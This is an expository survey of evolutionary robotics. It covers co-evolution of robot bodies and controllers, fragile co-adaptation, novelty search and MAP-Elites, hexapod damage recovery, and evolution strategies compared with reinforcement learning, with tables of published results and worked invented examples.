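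The team built six copies of one design and suppressed the tiny beating hairs that frog skin normally grows, so any movement had to come from the muscle. Across 27 ten-minute trials, the organisms' direction of movement matched the simulation's prediction to a statistically significant degree. When the team turned the design upside down, it traveled significantly less far both in simulation and in the dish. The experiment tested these two predictions on only one design.

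### Does the body do the controller's work?

Researchers often say that a soft body does part of the work of control, an idea known as morphological computation. The idea is hard to test because body and controller are not always separate. In Cheney's robots, the arrangement of the two active materials sets the timing of every part, so the arrangement is also the controller. Whether the body deserves credit for the resulting gait is therefore partly a matter of definition.

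The passive fins in Corucci's swimmers are a better example, because no signal reaches them. A direct test would be to stiffen only the fins of an evolved swimmer and measure how much speed it lost. Corucci and colleagues did not report such a test.

Kriegman's experiment instead removed control information by timing the contractions at random. The evolved shapes still moved in a consistent direction, so the direction must have come largely from the layout of the body. The evidence from the living copies is less clear, because their muscle cells synchronized spontaneously, which gave them coordination that the simulation did not have.

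*Beyond Task Reward* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much performance remains when a body that evolved with a trained network gets a much simpler controller. Zhang took bodies evolved in Evolution Gym, replaced their networks with controllers with no sensory input, and searched for the best settings for each body. The table gives the median score of 119 bodies on three tasks. The score mostly reflects forward distance.

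| Controller | Flat ground | Carrying a box | Down a staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every active voxel holds one length | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| All swell in unison | 1.26 | 0.14 | 1.11 |
| A wave of swelling crosses the body | 2.96 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| Trained network with sensors | 6.81 | 1.06 | 3.62 |

A body with no rhythm does not move, so the body cannot replace the controller. But the symmetrical two-voxel creature would not move if its voxels swelled in unison, so the score of 1.26 on flat ground must come from the shapes and materials of the evolved bodies. A wave with four adjustable parameters achieves less than half of the trained score on flat ground, but essentially all of it when carrying a box.

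Bodies that score equally well with trained networks can depend on them to very different degrees. Two walkers scored 10.58 and 10.60 with their networks, but 5.93 and 2.12 with the wave, so the first body seems to depend far less on its network. However, when Zhang timed the voxels by their order in a list instead of their position in the body, the second walker scored higher, 2.06 to 1.66. Across 874 bodies, the rankings under the two simple controllers agreed only moderately (correlations of 0.50 to 0.63). Zhang therefore does not treat the remaining score as a measure of the body's contribution, and reports it only together with the simple controller that produced it.

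## Why body and controller are hard to evolve together

Zhang's second walker did badly without the network it had trained with. Something similar happens in evolution whenever a mutation changes a body and leaves its controller alone. Many researchers think this mismatch is why evolved bodies have hardly become more complex since 1994, even though computers are enormously faster. In *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (2017), Cheney, Bongard and colleagues counted an average of about six segments in the creatures Sims pictured, and found no significant increase in surveys of later robots.

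Researchers mostly did not use the extra computing power to try more bodies. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (Strgar, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) tabulates nearly fifty earlier projects. One of Sims's runs covered about 30,000 designs. The largest run before 2024 covered 600,000, but many of those probably differed only in their controllers. The four projects that trained a separate controller for every body covered between 1,000 and 13,000 bodies. A few bodies did have many motors, such as the robots with up to 349 powered joints that Hornby and colleagues evolved in 2003, but those joints repeated a fixed rhythm and did not respond to sensors.

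### The leading explanation

Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2016), in *On the Difficulty of Co-Optimizing Morphology and Control in Evolved Virtual Creatures*, proposed the explanation that later papers call fragile co-adaptation:

1. Evolution tunes a controller to one particular body.
2. A mutation to the body changes what the same commands do.
3. The program scores the new body at once, with the controller inherited from its parent.
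4. The new body usually scores worse than its parent, even if it would do better with a controller of its own, so selection discards it.
5. The body therefore stops changing early in the run, and later progress comes from the controller.

The 2017 paper illustrates this with a creature whose legs grow longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each hip pushes just hard enough to swing a leg through 40 degrees, and a mutation makes the legs 20 percent longer. If the legs are uniform rods, their resistance to turning grows with the cube of their length, so it rises by 73 percent. The same push now swings them through only 23 degrees, and the creature's steps are about 30 percent shorter than its parent's. If the hips pushed hard enough to restore the 40-degree swing, its steps would be 20 percent longer than its parent's.

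A mutation to the controller usually does less damage than a mutation to the body, because the body still carries out commands in the same way.

### Does the body stop changing early?

The 2016 experiment evolved soft robots on a 7 × 7 × 7 grid, in 30 runs of 5,000 generations. One network laid out the body and another set the timing of the muscle voxels. The team froze either the body or the controller at various points and let only the other evolve after that. Freezing the body at generation 25 or later did not significantly lower the final score, but freezing the controller did until somewhere between generations 100 and 250. On average, the final body appeared at generation 558 and the mutation behind the best controller at generation 2,926.

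The figure of 25 generations is somewhat uncertain. One of the later freezes showed a nearly significant loss (p = 0.06), so 30 runs may have been too few to detect a modest loss. The runs ended with different bodies, most of which must have been local optima, so early freezing did not appear harmless simply because the search had already found the best body. Among the ten best runs, only the top two had changed their bodies after generation 1,000.

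### Giving new bodies time

If new bodies lose because their controllers are still suited to the old body, they should do better when the controllers have time to adapt. In the 2017 experiment, each robot had an age, the number of generations since its body last changed. A robot left the population only if another one scored higher and had a more recently changed body. The table shows averages over 30 runs on a 5 × 5 × 5 grid. An "overtake" occurs when a new body starts out worse than its parent and later beats it.

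| Protection for | Distance (voxels) | Overtakes by new bodies, per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| New controllers | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| New bodies | 32.0 | 76.7 |

Protecting new controllers relaxed selection just as much as protecting new bodies, but it did not help. The 47 percent gain therefore came from giving new bodies time, not from more lenient selection. Varying the ratio of body to controller mutations from 1:99 to 99:1 had not prevented early convergence either.

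On a 10 × 10 × 10 grid, many mutations alter only a few voxels, so Cheney and colleagues also tried resetting the age only when more than 20 percent of the voxels changed. Robots traveled an average of 33 voxels without protection, 43 with ordinary protection, and 61 with the threshold. For neural controllers with sensors, ordinary protection raised the distance only from 14 to 17 voxels, while the threshold raised it to 31. They chose 20 percent after trying seven values, and other kinds of robots would probably need a different threshold.

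### Good bodies that evolution misses

In *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, Mertan and Cheney (2024) looked for specific bodies that evolution should have found. They evolved flat voxel robots with neural controllers, and others whose active voxels alternated between swelling and shrinking at a fixed rhythm. The fixed-rhythm robots had no controller that could become mismatched with the body. Mertan and Cheney used two grid sizes and two terrains, flat ground and a soft bridge, with ten runs for each combination. The fixed-rhythm robots performed better in all four settings.

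They then evolved new neural controllers from scratch for the bodies that had evolved with the fixed rhythm. In three of the four settings, these robots beat the ones whose bodies and neural controllers had evolved together. Evolving new controllers for the co-evolved bodies made no difference, so the bodies were limiting those robots' performance. Evolving body and controller together had failed to find better bodies that neural controllers could use.

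The most complete evidence comes from *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, which maps the score of every viable body in a 3 × 3 grid. Mertan and Cheney scored each body using the best controller evolved for it over 300 generations. Only 308 of the 1.3 million bodies, about one in 4,200, were near-optimal, meaning that they scored in the top 30 percent of the range. Mertan and Cheney then ran three methods that evolve body and controller together, 100 times each for 10,000 generations, and looked up the resulting bodies on the map.

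| Method | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs that ended one mutation from a better body |
|---|---|---|
| Age-based selection, with random newcomers | 17 | 78 |
| MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method | 22 | 38 |
| Protection of new bodies | 13 | 57 |

A much smaller search that evolved only bodies, and took their scores from the map, consistently found near-optimal ones, so the bodies themselves were easy to search. Mertan and Cheney replayed the joint runs and found that all three methods regularly discarded bodies with higher mapped scores than the ones they kept. The map's scores are lower bounds, since the joint runs later found better controllers for 94,201 of the bodies, about 7 percent. The study was also limited to a small grid of nine voxels.

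Protection did worst on average, although it produced the best single robot. Mertan and Cheney suggest that the average was poor because their version protected every changed body, with no threshold. But protection without a threshold had worked well on the 5 × 5 × 5 grid in 2017. The controllers may explain the difference. In 2017 they only had to set the timing of the muscles, but Mertan and Cheney's had 1,417 weights, which may be too many to relearn under temporary protection.

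### Training a controller for every body

One remedy is to train a controller for each body before scoring it. Strgar and colleagues did this with a simulator that calculates how a small change in each controller weight would affect the distance travelled. They gave each body a random network and trained the network for 35 steps. One run tested 10,000 new bodies in each of 1,000 generations, about 10 million designs in total, with up to 453 motors each. New kinds of body kept appearing, and evolution favored bodies that made learning easier. The team built one of the simpler designs, with four powered springs, and the physical robot kept the gait it had in simulation.

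This supports the explanation, but the run also tested far more bodies than any earlier one, so the training cannot take all the credit.

Training that stops too early brings back a version of the original problem. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* describes a body's learning curve with two numbers:

score after C rounds of training = A · tanh(α · C / 3000)

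*A* is the score the body can eventually reach, and α is how quickly it gets there. In an invented example, body P has *A* = 6 and α = 4, while body Q has *A* = 10 and α = 1.2.

| Rounds of training | Body P | Body Q |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| 3,000 | 6.0 | 8.3 |

With 1,000 rounds of training, a common choice in earlier work, selection keeps the wrong body. Among 250 good bodies evolved for carrying a box, learning speed and final score had a correlation of only 0.05, so picking fast learners is a poor way to find the best bodies. A 2021 experiment by Agrim Gupta and colleagues found that evolved bodies learned faster over the generations. The 2026 experiments reproduced that trend with short training but not with long training, so it may come from stopping training too early. Gupta's robots were rigid and these were soft, so this explanation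 may not apply to his results.

The paper's remedy, AdaControl, trains every body for 500 rounds and picks provisional survivors. If the survivors learn more than 10 percent faster than the population average, training continues for another 100 rounds, up to 2,000 in total. On three tasks, AdaControl used 65 to 81 percent less training than a fixed 3,000 rounds and found bodies about as good.

### Sharing what controllers have learned

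An approach that needs less computation is to start each new controller from one that already works. In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots*, de Bruin, Glette and colleagues (2026) gave each new body 50 attempts to find a good controller, and the first eight used controllers from the previous generation. They compared seven ways of choosing the "teachers" that supplied these controllers, including the parent, the best robot, the most similar robots and random ones, on four tasks with 20 runs each. Every method except learning from a single random robot beat learning without teachers on at least three tasks. Eight teachers generally did better than one, though the difference was seldom significant.

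de Bruin and colleagues then trained the winning bodies again from scratch, with 500 attempts each, and the differences disappeared. Sharing had produced better controllers within a small budget, but no better bodies. This is awkward for fragile co-adaptation, because a better first score for new bodies should also improve the choice of bodies. Fifty attempts may already have been enough to judge a body fairly in these tasks.

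The most ambitious version of sharing uses one controller for many bodies. In *Bridging Body and Brain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) feed the same short list of numbers to the network that designs the body and the network that controls it, so a change to the list alters both. Over twelve simulated tasks, their method earned an average of 69 percent more final reward than StackelbergPPO, a leading earlier method, and learned 2.5 times as fast. Removing the list from either network lowered performance. The AdaControl paper warns that inherited and shared controllers can favor the bodies they have trained on most, which would give early bodies the same advantage as before.

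Training a controller for each body separately can also miss better controllers. For the five best bodies on the 3 × 3 map, the best controllers came from lineages whose bodies had changed. For two of the five, ten attempts to evolve a controller for the finished body alone all stalled at much lower scores. Changing bodies may have helped the controllers escape local optima. Mertan and Cheney concede that the comparison was uneven, since they had picked the winning controllers from 300 runs, each with twice the computation.

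### Is searching over bodies worth it?

In *Co-Design Gym*, Newatia, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) compared four methods of optimizing design and controller together on 35 tasks, from running robots to power grids, with four hours per run. No method was best on most tasks; they came first on 13, 9, 9 and 4. The team also ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the standard design for 22 of the tasks, and it beat all four methods on 9 of them.

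In principle, a search over designs cannot lose this comparison. If J\*(e) is the best score that any controller can reach with design *e*, then

design gap of e = (highest J\* of any design) − J\*(e)

In principle, searching over bodies as well as controllers can't do worse than keeping the standard body, because the search can choose that body. When it does worse in practice, it has spent time on other designs that it needed for improving the controller. On a scale where 0 is random control and 100 is a theoretical or physical ceiling, the best methods scored 36 on a simulated cheetah, 23 on a four-legged "ant" and 10 on a one-legged hopper. These low scores probably overstate the room for improvement, because the ceilings may be far above what any real design could reach.

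### Other explanations

*Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) lists three other suggested reasons why bodies have stayed simple: poor encodings, too little diversity in the population, and environments that do not require complex bodies.

There is fairly good evidence that a lack of diversity is not the main cause. MAP-Elites deliberately keeps a range of bodies, yet its final scores on the 3 × 3 map were statistically indistinguishable from those of age-based selection. Encodings also seem unlikely to be the main cause. Bodies converged early both under pattern-producing networks in 2016 and under direct encodings in 2024. On the map, the body-only search succeeded with the same encoding as the joint searches that failed. But nine voxels leave little room for the repeated parts that indirect encodings handle well, so a poor encoding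 could still hold back larger bodies.

Simple environments are harder to rule out as a cause of simple bodies. Fragile co-adaptation explains why a body falls short of the best possible score, but not why it is simple. The best body for crossing a flat floor may also be simple. When Cheney and colleagues protected new bodies on the larger grid, all ten of the best runs ended with the same body, which suggests that the search improved without finding a wider range of designs.

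An experiment to separate these explanations would have to vary both training and terrain, and measure the complexity of the bodies as well as their scores. Some populations would score new bodies with inherited controllers, and others would train each body fully. Both groups would evolve on flat and on varied ground, with the same encoding and number of bodies. If full training produced more complex bodies even on flat ground, fragile co-adaptation would be the better explanation. If complexity increased only on varied ground, the environment would matter more. Mertan and Cheney's 2024 study came close to this design, with two controllers and two terrains, but it compared scores and shapes rather than complexity, and its fixed-rhythm controller could not respond to the ground.

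## Searching for many different gaits

Protecting new bodies helped Cheney's robots travel farther but did not make them more varied, and Sims got variety only by starting many separate runs. Since 2008 researchers have developed search methods that reward variety itself, at first to get past local optima and later to give a robot alternative gaits in case it breaks a leg.

### Scores that mislead

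A fitness function is deceptive if improvements in the score lead away from the best solution. Suppose two-legged creatures are scored on how far they travel. In a random population, the creatures that fall farthest forward score highest, and their descendants fall a little farther. A creature that swings its legs rhythmically but topples on the spot may be closer to walking, yet selection discards it.

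Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that most remedies for local optima still depend on the misleading score. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores it. The designer picks a behavior descriptor, a few numbers that say how a creature behaves, and the program scores each creature by how much it differs from the most similar ones:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

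Here μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest neighbors of creature *x* in behavior space, whose axes are the descriptor's numbers. The neighbors come from the current population and an archive of earlier creatures that were highly novel when they appeared. Selection and mutation work as before.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the descriptor is the place where the creature ends up and *k* is 2. Earlier creatures ended at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres. A new creature that falls forward to 0.5 metres has a novelty of (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25, and one that staggers backward to −0.7 metres has a novelty of (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85. Novelty search therefore favors the second creature, although a score based on forward distance would favor the first. Once several creatures have staggered backward, doing so again has low novelty, and eventually a creature can reach a new place only by taking steps.

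### Walking without a reward for distance

Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated walker with two legs, no torso and ball-shaped feet. Its controller was a continuous-time recurrent network whose only inputs were two sensors that detected whether each foot touched the ground. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. The descriptor consisted of the walker's two position coordinates, recorded once a second for 15 seconds, or 30 numbers in total. They ran NEAT 50 times with novelty as the score and 50 times with distance.

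| | Novelty | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of each run's best walker | 4.04 m | 2.88 m |
| Best walker of all runs | 13.7 m | 6.8 m |
| Average connections in the best networks | 88 | 273 |

Only three of the 50 distance runs produced a walker that travelled more than four metres. More than 40 percent of the distance runs ended with creatures that took fewer than four steps, while 80 percent of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait.

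However, novelty search favoured distance slightly more than Lehman and Stanley suggest. To match their fitness function, they squared each position before comparing walkers. The gap between 3 and 4 metres therefore counted as 7 units and the gap between 0 and 1 metre as 1, so a walker that went far was more likely to look novel. The result may also be sensitive to the set-up. In a student project, *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, selecting for distance outperformed selecting for novelty by a wide margin in every experiment.

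### When novelty comes too easily

Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for new behaviors need not go on endlessly, because physics and the body limit what a creature can do, and many genotypes lead to the same behavior. NEAT also tries simple networks before complicated ones.

They tested the objection on a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends lie close to the goal. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs when it compared robots by their final positions. Selecting for closeness to the goal solved it in 3 runs, and choosing parents at random solved it in 4. Comparing robots by 200 points along their paths, or 400 numbers per robot, did not significantly slow novelty search. But when the researchers removed two outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could keep reaching new places outside without learning to steer around walls.

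The objection therefore seems right when novelty is easy to produce without any skill, but a long descriptor is not a problem in itself. Lehman and Stanley point out that rewarding closeness to the goal did no better than rewarding novelty in the open maze, with 2 successes in 100. They also suggest counting a creature's novelty only if it meets some minimal standard.

### Competing only with similar bodies

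Novel bodies are even easier to evolve without any skill at moving, because a body can be unusual and never move. Lehman and Stanley's *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (2011) therefore combined novelty with competition between similar creatures. It used Krcah's modern version of Sims's system and described each body by height, mass and number of active joints.

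A creature's local competition score is the number of its 15 nearest neighbors in this space that travel less far than it does. A tall hopper that covers 3 metres and beats 12 of its neighbors would score higher than a low four-legged creature that covers 20 metres but beats only 9 of its own. The multi-objective search kept separate scores for novelty and local competition, along with a third that protected unusual genotypes.

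The researchers compared four versions, with 15 runs each of 1,000 creatures and 500 generations:

- Distance alone usually converged on one kind of body.
- Novelty alone produced varied bodies that could not travel effectively.
- Novelty with ordinary competition on distance produced the farthest travelers, but usually also converged on one kind of body.
- Novelty with local competition covered the range of bodies as well as novelty alone did, and its best creatures traveled about as far as those from distance alone.

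The final population of one typical run with local competition included a tall one-legged hopper, a heavy crab-like creature and a four-legged one that balanced with its tail. Across all body types, this version also came closest to the best distance that any run had achieved with each type, as expected, since local competition selects for almost exactly this. The variety did not reduce distance compared with selecting for distance alone, but it did compared with novelty plus ordinary competition.

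### MAP-Elites on a small grid

MAP-Elites, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites", gets a similar result with simpler bookkeeping. It is the best-known quality-diversity method, a search for a collection of solutions that behave differently and are each good of their kind. It works as follows:

1. Divide behavior space into cells.
2. Simulate some random creatures, and record each one's score and descriptor.
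3. Put each creature in the cell that matches its descriptor. If the cell already has an occupant, keep only the one with the higher score.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its creature and mutate the copy.
5. Simulate the copy and place it by the same rule, then return to step 4.

In an invented example, the descriptor of a two-legged creature is the share of time each foot touches the ground. Each share is classed as low (up to a third), middle or high (above two thirds), which gives nine cells.

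| Creature | Origin | Left foot | Right foot | Distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | random | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.5 m | Fills the high–high cell |
| B | random | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.1 m | Fills the high–low cell |
| C | mutant of A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.3 m | Deleted, because A is better |
| D | mutant of B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.9 m | Fills the middle–middle cell |
| E | mutant of D | 0.55 | 0.60 | 2.4 m | Replaces D |
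| F | mutant of E | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.6 m | Replaces B |

D is worse than its parent, so a search that kept only the best creature would have deleted it. This search keeps it because no other creature moves the way it does, and its child E is the best walker so far. E's child then improves on B's lopsided gait.

In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue that good solutions of different kinds have much in common, so their genotypes probably lie close together. That would explain why mutating a good creature of one kind often produces a good one of another. They also note that MAP-Elites needs very many evaluations.

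### A six-legged robot with 13,000 gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), a robot used a MAP-Elites grid to recover from damage. The robot had six legs, 18 motors and a depth camera for estimating its own speed. Each leg followed two rhythmic signals, each with an amplitude, a phase and a duty cycle, so a gait had 36 parameters. Each parameter could take 21 values, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible gaits.

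The descriptor was the duty factor of each leg, the share of time the leg touches the ground. With five levels for each of six legs, the grid had 15,625 cells. The score was the distance the simulated, undamaged robot covered in five seconds. After 40 million iterations, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the grid held about 13,000 gaits. In a separate comparison with 20 million evaluations each, MAP-Elites filled 83 percent of the cells with gaits averaging 0.22 metres per second, while random sampling filled 55 percent with gaits averaging 0.06.

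The second stage, on the real robot, starts when its speed drops. The researchers call the whole procedure Intelligent Trial and Error. The robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures the result, and corrects its predictions for similar gaits with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every prediction an uncertainty. The full update is

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(measured speeds − predicted speeds)

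*P(x)* is the speed that the map predicts for gait *x*. The vector *k* holds the similarity of *x* to each tested gait, and the matrix *K* holds the similarities among the tested gaits, plus a little measurement noise. After a single test, this is almost exactly

new prediction = map's prediction + similarity × (measured speed − predicted speed)

The similarity falls from 1 toward 0 as the duty factors diverge. In this example, with invented speeds but Cully's similarity formula, the robot has tested gait P:

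| Gait | Distance from P in duty factors | Similarity to P | Map's prediction | After testing P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0.32 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Q | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.30 m/s | 0.09 m/s |
| R | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.28 m/s | 0.26 m/s |

If P failed because it relies on a broken leg, Q probably does too, so the robot tries R next. The program adds 0.05 times the uncertainty to each prediction when it chooses, to encourage some exploration, but that doesn't change the choice here.

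The damaged robot stops searching when its best measured speed is at least 90 percent of the highest speed it still predicts for any gait. If that measured speed is 0.25 metres per second and the highest remaining prediction is 0.27, the threshold is 0.243 and the search ends. When a gait is slower than predicted, the robot lowers its predictions, so the threshold falls. The researchers also set a limit of 20 tests, which the robot reached in 2 of 240 experiments.

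### Recovery in about a minute

Cully and colleagues compared the chosen gaits with a standard hand-designed tripod gait. Each row below covers 40 experiments on the physical robot, using eight separately evolved maps.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Median after adaptation | Middle 90 percent of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s | 0.26–0.36 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s | 0.18–0.31 |
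| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s | 0.18–0.26 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s | 0.17–0.26 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.12–0.24 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.21–0.33 |

Adaptation to the four kinds of damage took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it was made for six working legs and cannot adapt.

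The simulated control experiments are more demanding. In each, the program removed one leg, and the methods had either 17 or 150 trials to find a fast gait. Some methods searched the map, while others searched the 36 parameters directly. The policy gradient method used here is a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates which small parameter changes increase speed.

| Method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
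|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Trial and Error | 0.26 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Random choice from the map | 0.21 m/s | 0.26 m/s |
| Bayesian optimization on the map, without its speed predictions | 0.20 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| Policy gradient on the map | 0.13 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Bayesian optimization on the 36 parameters | 0.04 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Policy gradient on the 36 parameters | 0.02 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

Bayesian optimization is a general method that repeatedly runs a test, updates a model and chooses the next test. Without the map, it found no working gait in 17 trials. Gaits chosen at random from the map reached about four fifths of the full method's speed. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the 40 million simulated trials before the damage, and the rest comes from using Bayesian optimization to choose the tests.

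### What the robot's recovery depends on

The map comes from a simulator, so the method requires a robot that can be simulated reasonably well. The simulation can be imperfect, because tests on the real robot correct for the reality gap in the same way that they correct for damage. In simulated tests on slopes of up to 10 degrees, damaged robots using a map made on flat ground still found gaits faster than 0.2 metres per second within 15 trials. Steeper slopes gave worse results and took more trials.

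The choice of descriptor mattered little for the hexapod. Cully and colleagues tried ten other sets of measurements, such as the energy each leg used or how the body tilted. After 17 trials, the median speed with each set was within 17 percent of the median speed with duty factors. Even six measurements drawn at random from a list of 63 gave 0.232 metres per second, compared with 0.241 for duty factors. But people had compiled that list to describe walking, so the test doesn't show that any descriptor would work.

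A map also cannot help if it contains no suitable behavior. The same researchers tested a robotic arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin after each of 14 kinds of damage. It succeeded in every run with 12 kinds of damage. For the other two, the map did not contain the necessary movements, and the arm succeeded in only 60 and 80 percent of runs.

The hexapod also started every trial from the same state, which Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and Mouret (2016), in *Towards semi-episodic learning for robot damage recovery*, call the method's main limitation. Their version predicts where each movement will take the robot instead of how well the robot will perform a fixed task, so the robot can learn while it heads for a target. In simulation, a hexapod with a missing leg reached its target in fewer steps than with two variants of the original method, though the researchers describe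 their experiments as preliminary.

### Quality diversity in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has continued to avoid resetting the robot between trials. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) argues that a gait that looks good in a short trial may fail with continued use. Kim's method first simulates each candidate gait over many repetitions, then uses the results to guide short, reset-free trials. In 108 tests on a simulated hexapod, Kim scored the final gait from 0 to 1 on speed, straightness, energy use and stability. The method's average score was 0.106 higher than that of a baseline inspired by Intelligent Trial and Error, and its share of very poor final gaits was 28 percentage points lower. The baseline did not reproduce the 2014 method, and it and Kim's method each chose from just 24 gaits. Removing the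 long-run predictions from the ranking gave inconclusive results, so they may not explain the gain.

*Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) describes a method that evolves a new gait after the damage, in a fast simulation of the damaged body, instead of using the map. With it, a hexapod with 24 joints recovered within an hour. Cully's robot needed about a minute, but only after two weeks of preparation.

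*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) describes a shift from simple gaits to controllers that respond to sensors. Some researchers have also trained one controller to reproduce many evolved skills in response to spoken or written instructions. Others use quality diversity to generate varied terrain rather than gaits, as in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025).

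Neural controllers make the search much larger. A network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons has more than 16,000 weights between those layers alone, and random changes to them rarely produce useful movement. Several methods therefore use reinforcement learning to find better changes. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) instead uses a single large controller, trained beforehand on recordings of varied behavior. MAP-Elites mutates only the 50 numbers that select what this controller does.

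Each of their runs used 200,000 simulated trials to fill a grid of 2,500 cells, compared with 40 million trials for the hexapod, though the 200,000 doesn't include the earlier training. On navigation and object-handling tasks with rare rewards, the new method found many good solutions, while the methods that searched the network weights scored close to zero. On ordinary walking and running, where distance or speed gives a signal from the start, the new method learned faster but ended with a modest advantage.

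## Evolution strategies, genetic algorithms and random search against deep reinforcement learning

Evolution can also train large controllers without help from reinforcement learning. In 2017 and 2018, a few groups taught simulated bodies to walk with little more than random changes to a controller's weights, and did about as well as many reinforcement learning methods of the time. These results reopened the question of which kind of search suits locomotion, and made people doubt whether the standard walking tests were hard enough to compare the methods.

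### Random actions and random parameters

Most reinforcement learning methods for locomotion try new behavior by adding randomness to the actions. At every time step the policy computes a torque for each joint and adds a small random amount to it, and a policy-gradient method then reinforces the actions that led to higher reward. An evolution strategy instead makes small random changes to the policy's weights before each trial, keeps the weights fixed until the trial ends, and uses only the total score.

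Suppose a hopper's knee torque is one weight multiplied by the knee angle. Randomly varying the actions makes the knee push slightly too hard at one time step and slightly too softly at the next, and much of this cancels out over a stride. A random change to the weight might instead make the knee push 5 percent harder in every posture for the whole trial, so a different gait can last long enough to affect the score.

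Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, compared the variance of gradient estimates from evolution strategies and policy-gradient reinforcement learning in long trials. If each action has little influence on the total score, the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of time steps, because every step adds randomness, whereas the variance of the evolution strategy's estimate does not depend on the number of steps. Reinforcement learning can reduce its variance by discounting later rewards or learning to predict them, but both can bias the estimate when actions have lasting effects.

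A weakness of the evolution strategy is that, in the general case, the number of updates it needs grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the size of the network. For example, feeding every sensor reading to a linear controller twice doubles the number of weights but makes the task no harder.

### Deriving the update

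Let F(θ) be the score of a controller with one parameter, θ. The evolution strategy climbs a blurred version of this score:

J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε)

Here ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the perturbations. Writing *x* for the perturbed parameter θ + σε, the average is

J(θ) = ∫ F(x) · p(x) dx, where p(x) = exp(−(x − θ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

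Only *p* depends on θ. Its slope with respect to θ is p(x) · (x − θ)/σ², and since x − θ = σε, this equals p(x) · ε/σ. Therefore

dJ/dθ = (1/σ) · average of F(θ + σε) · ε

The right-hand side contains only scores and random numbers, so the program never has to differentiate the simulator or the network. With *n* perturbations and a learning rate α, the update is

new θ = θ + α · (1/nσ) · (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

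With many parameters, θ and each ε become lists of numbers and the formula stays the same.

In an invented example, θ is 1.0, σ is 0.1 and the program draws ε = 0.5. It also tests the mirror image, ε = −0.5. The creature with θ = 1.05 travels 4.2 metres and the one with θ = 0.95 travels 3.8 metres. Each trial on its own gives a useless estimate of the slope:

4.2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 21

3.8 × (−0.5) / 0.1 = −19

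The mirrored pair's average gives a slope estimate of 1, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises θ from 1 to 1.05. Mirroring helps because it cancels out the distance that both creatures cover regardless of the perturbation. The true slope is 4 metres per unit of θ, since a change of 0.1 added 0.4 metres. A pair's estimate is the true slope multiplied by ε², which is 0.25 here. Because ε² averages 1, the average over many pairs approaches the true slope.

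The blurring also helps with the sudden failures that are common in walking. Suppose a creature covers 3 metres if θ is above 1 and falls at once otherwise. At θ = 0.9 the slope of F is zero, so a method that relied on it would learn nothing. But with σ at 0.1, about 16 percent of the perturbed creatures have θ above 1, and the slope of J is about 7 metres per unit of θ.

### A humanoid in ten minutes

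Salimans and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used this update on the standard MuJoCo locomotion tasks in OpenAI Gym, a collection of test problems. The bodies include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah", all confined to a vertical plane, as well as a swimmer, a four-legged "ant" and a three-dimensional humanoid.

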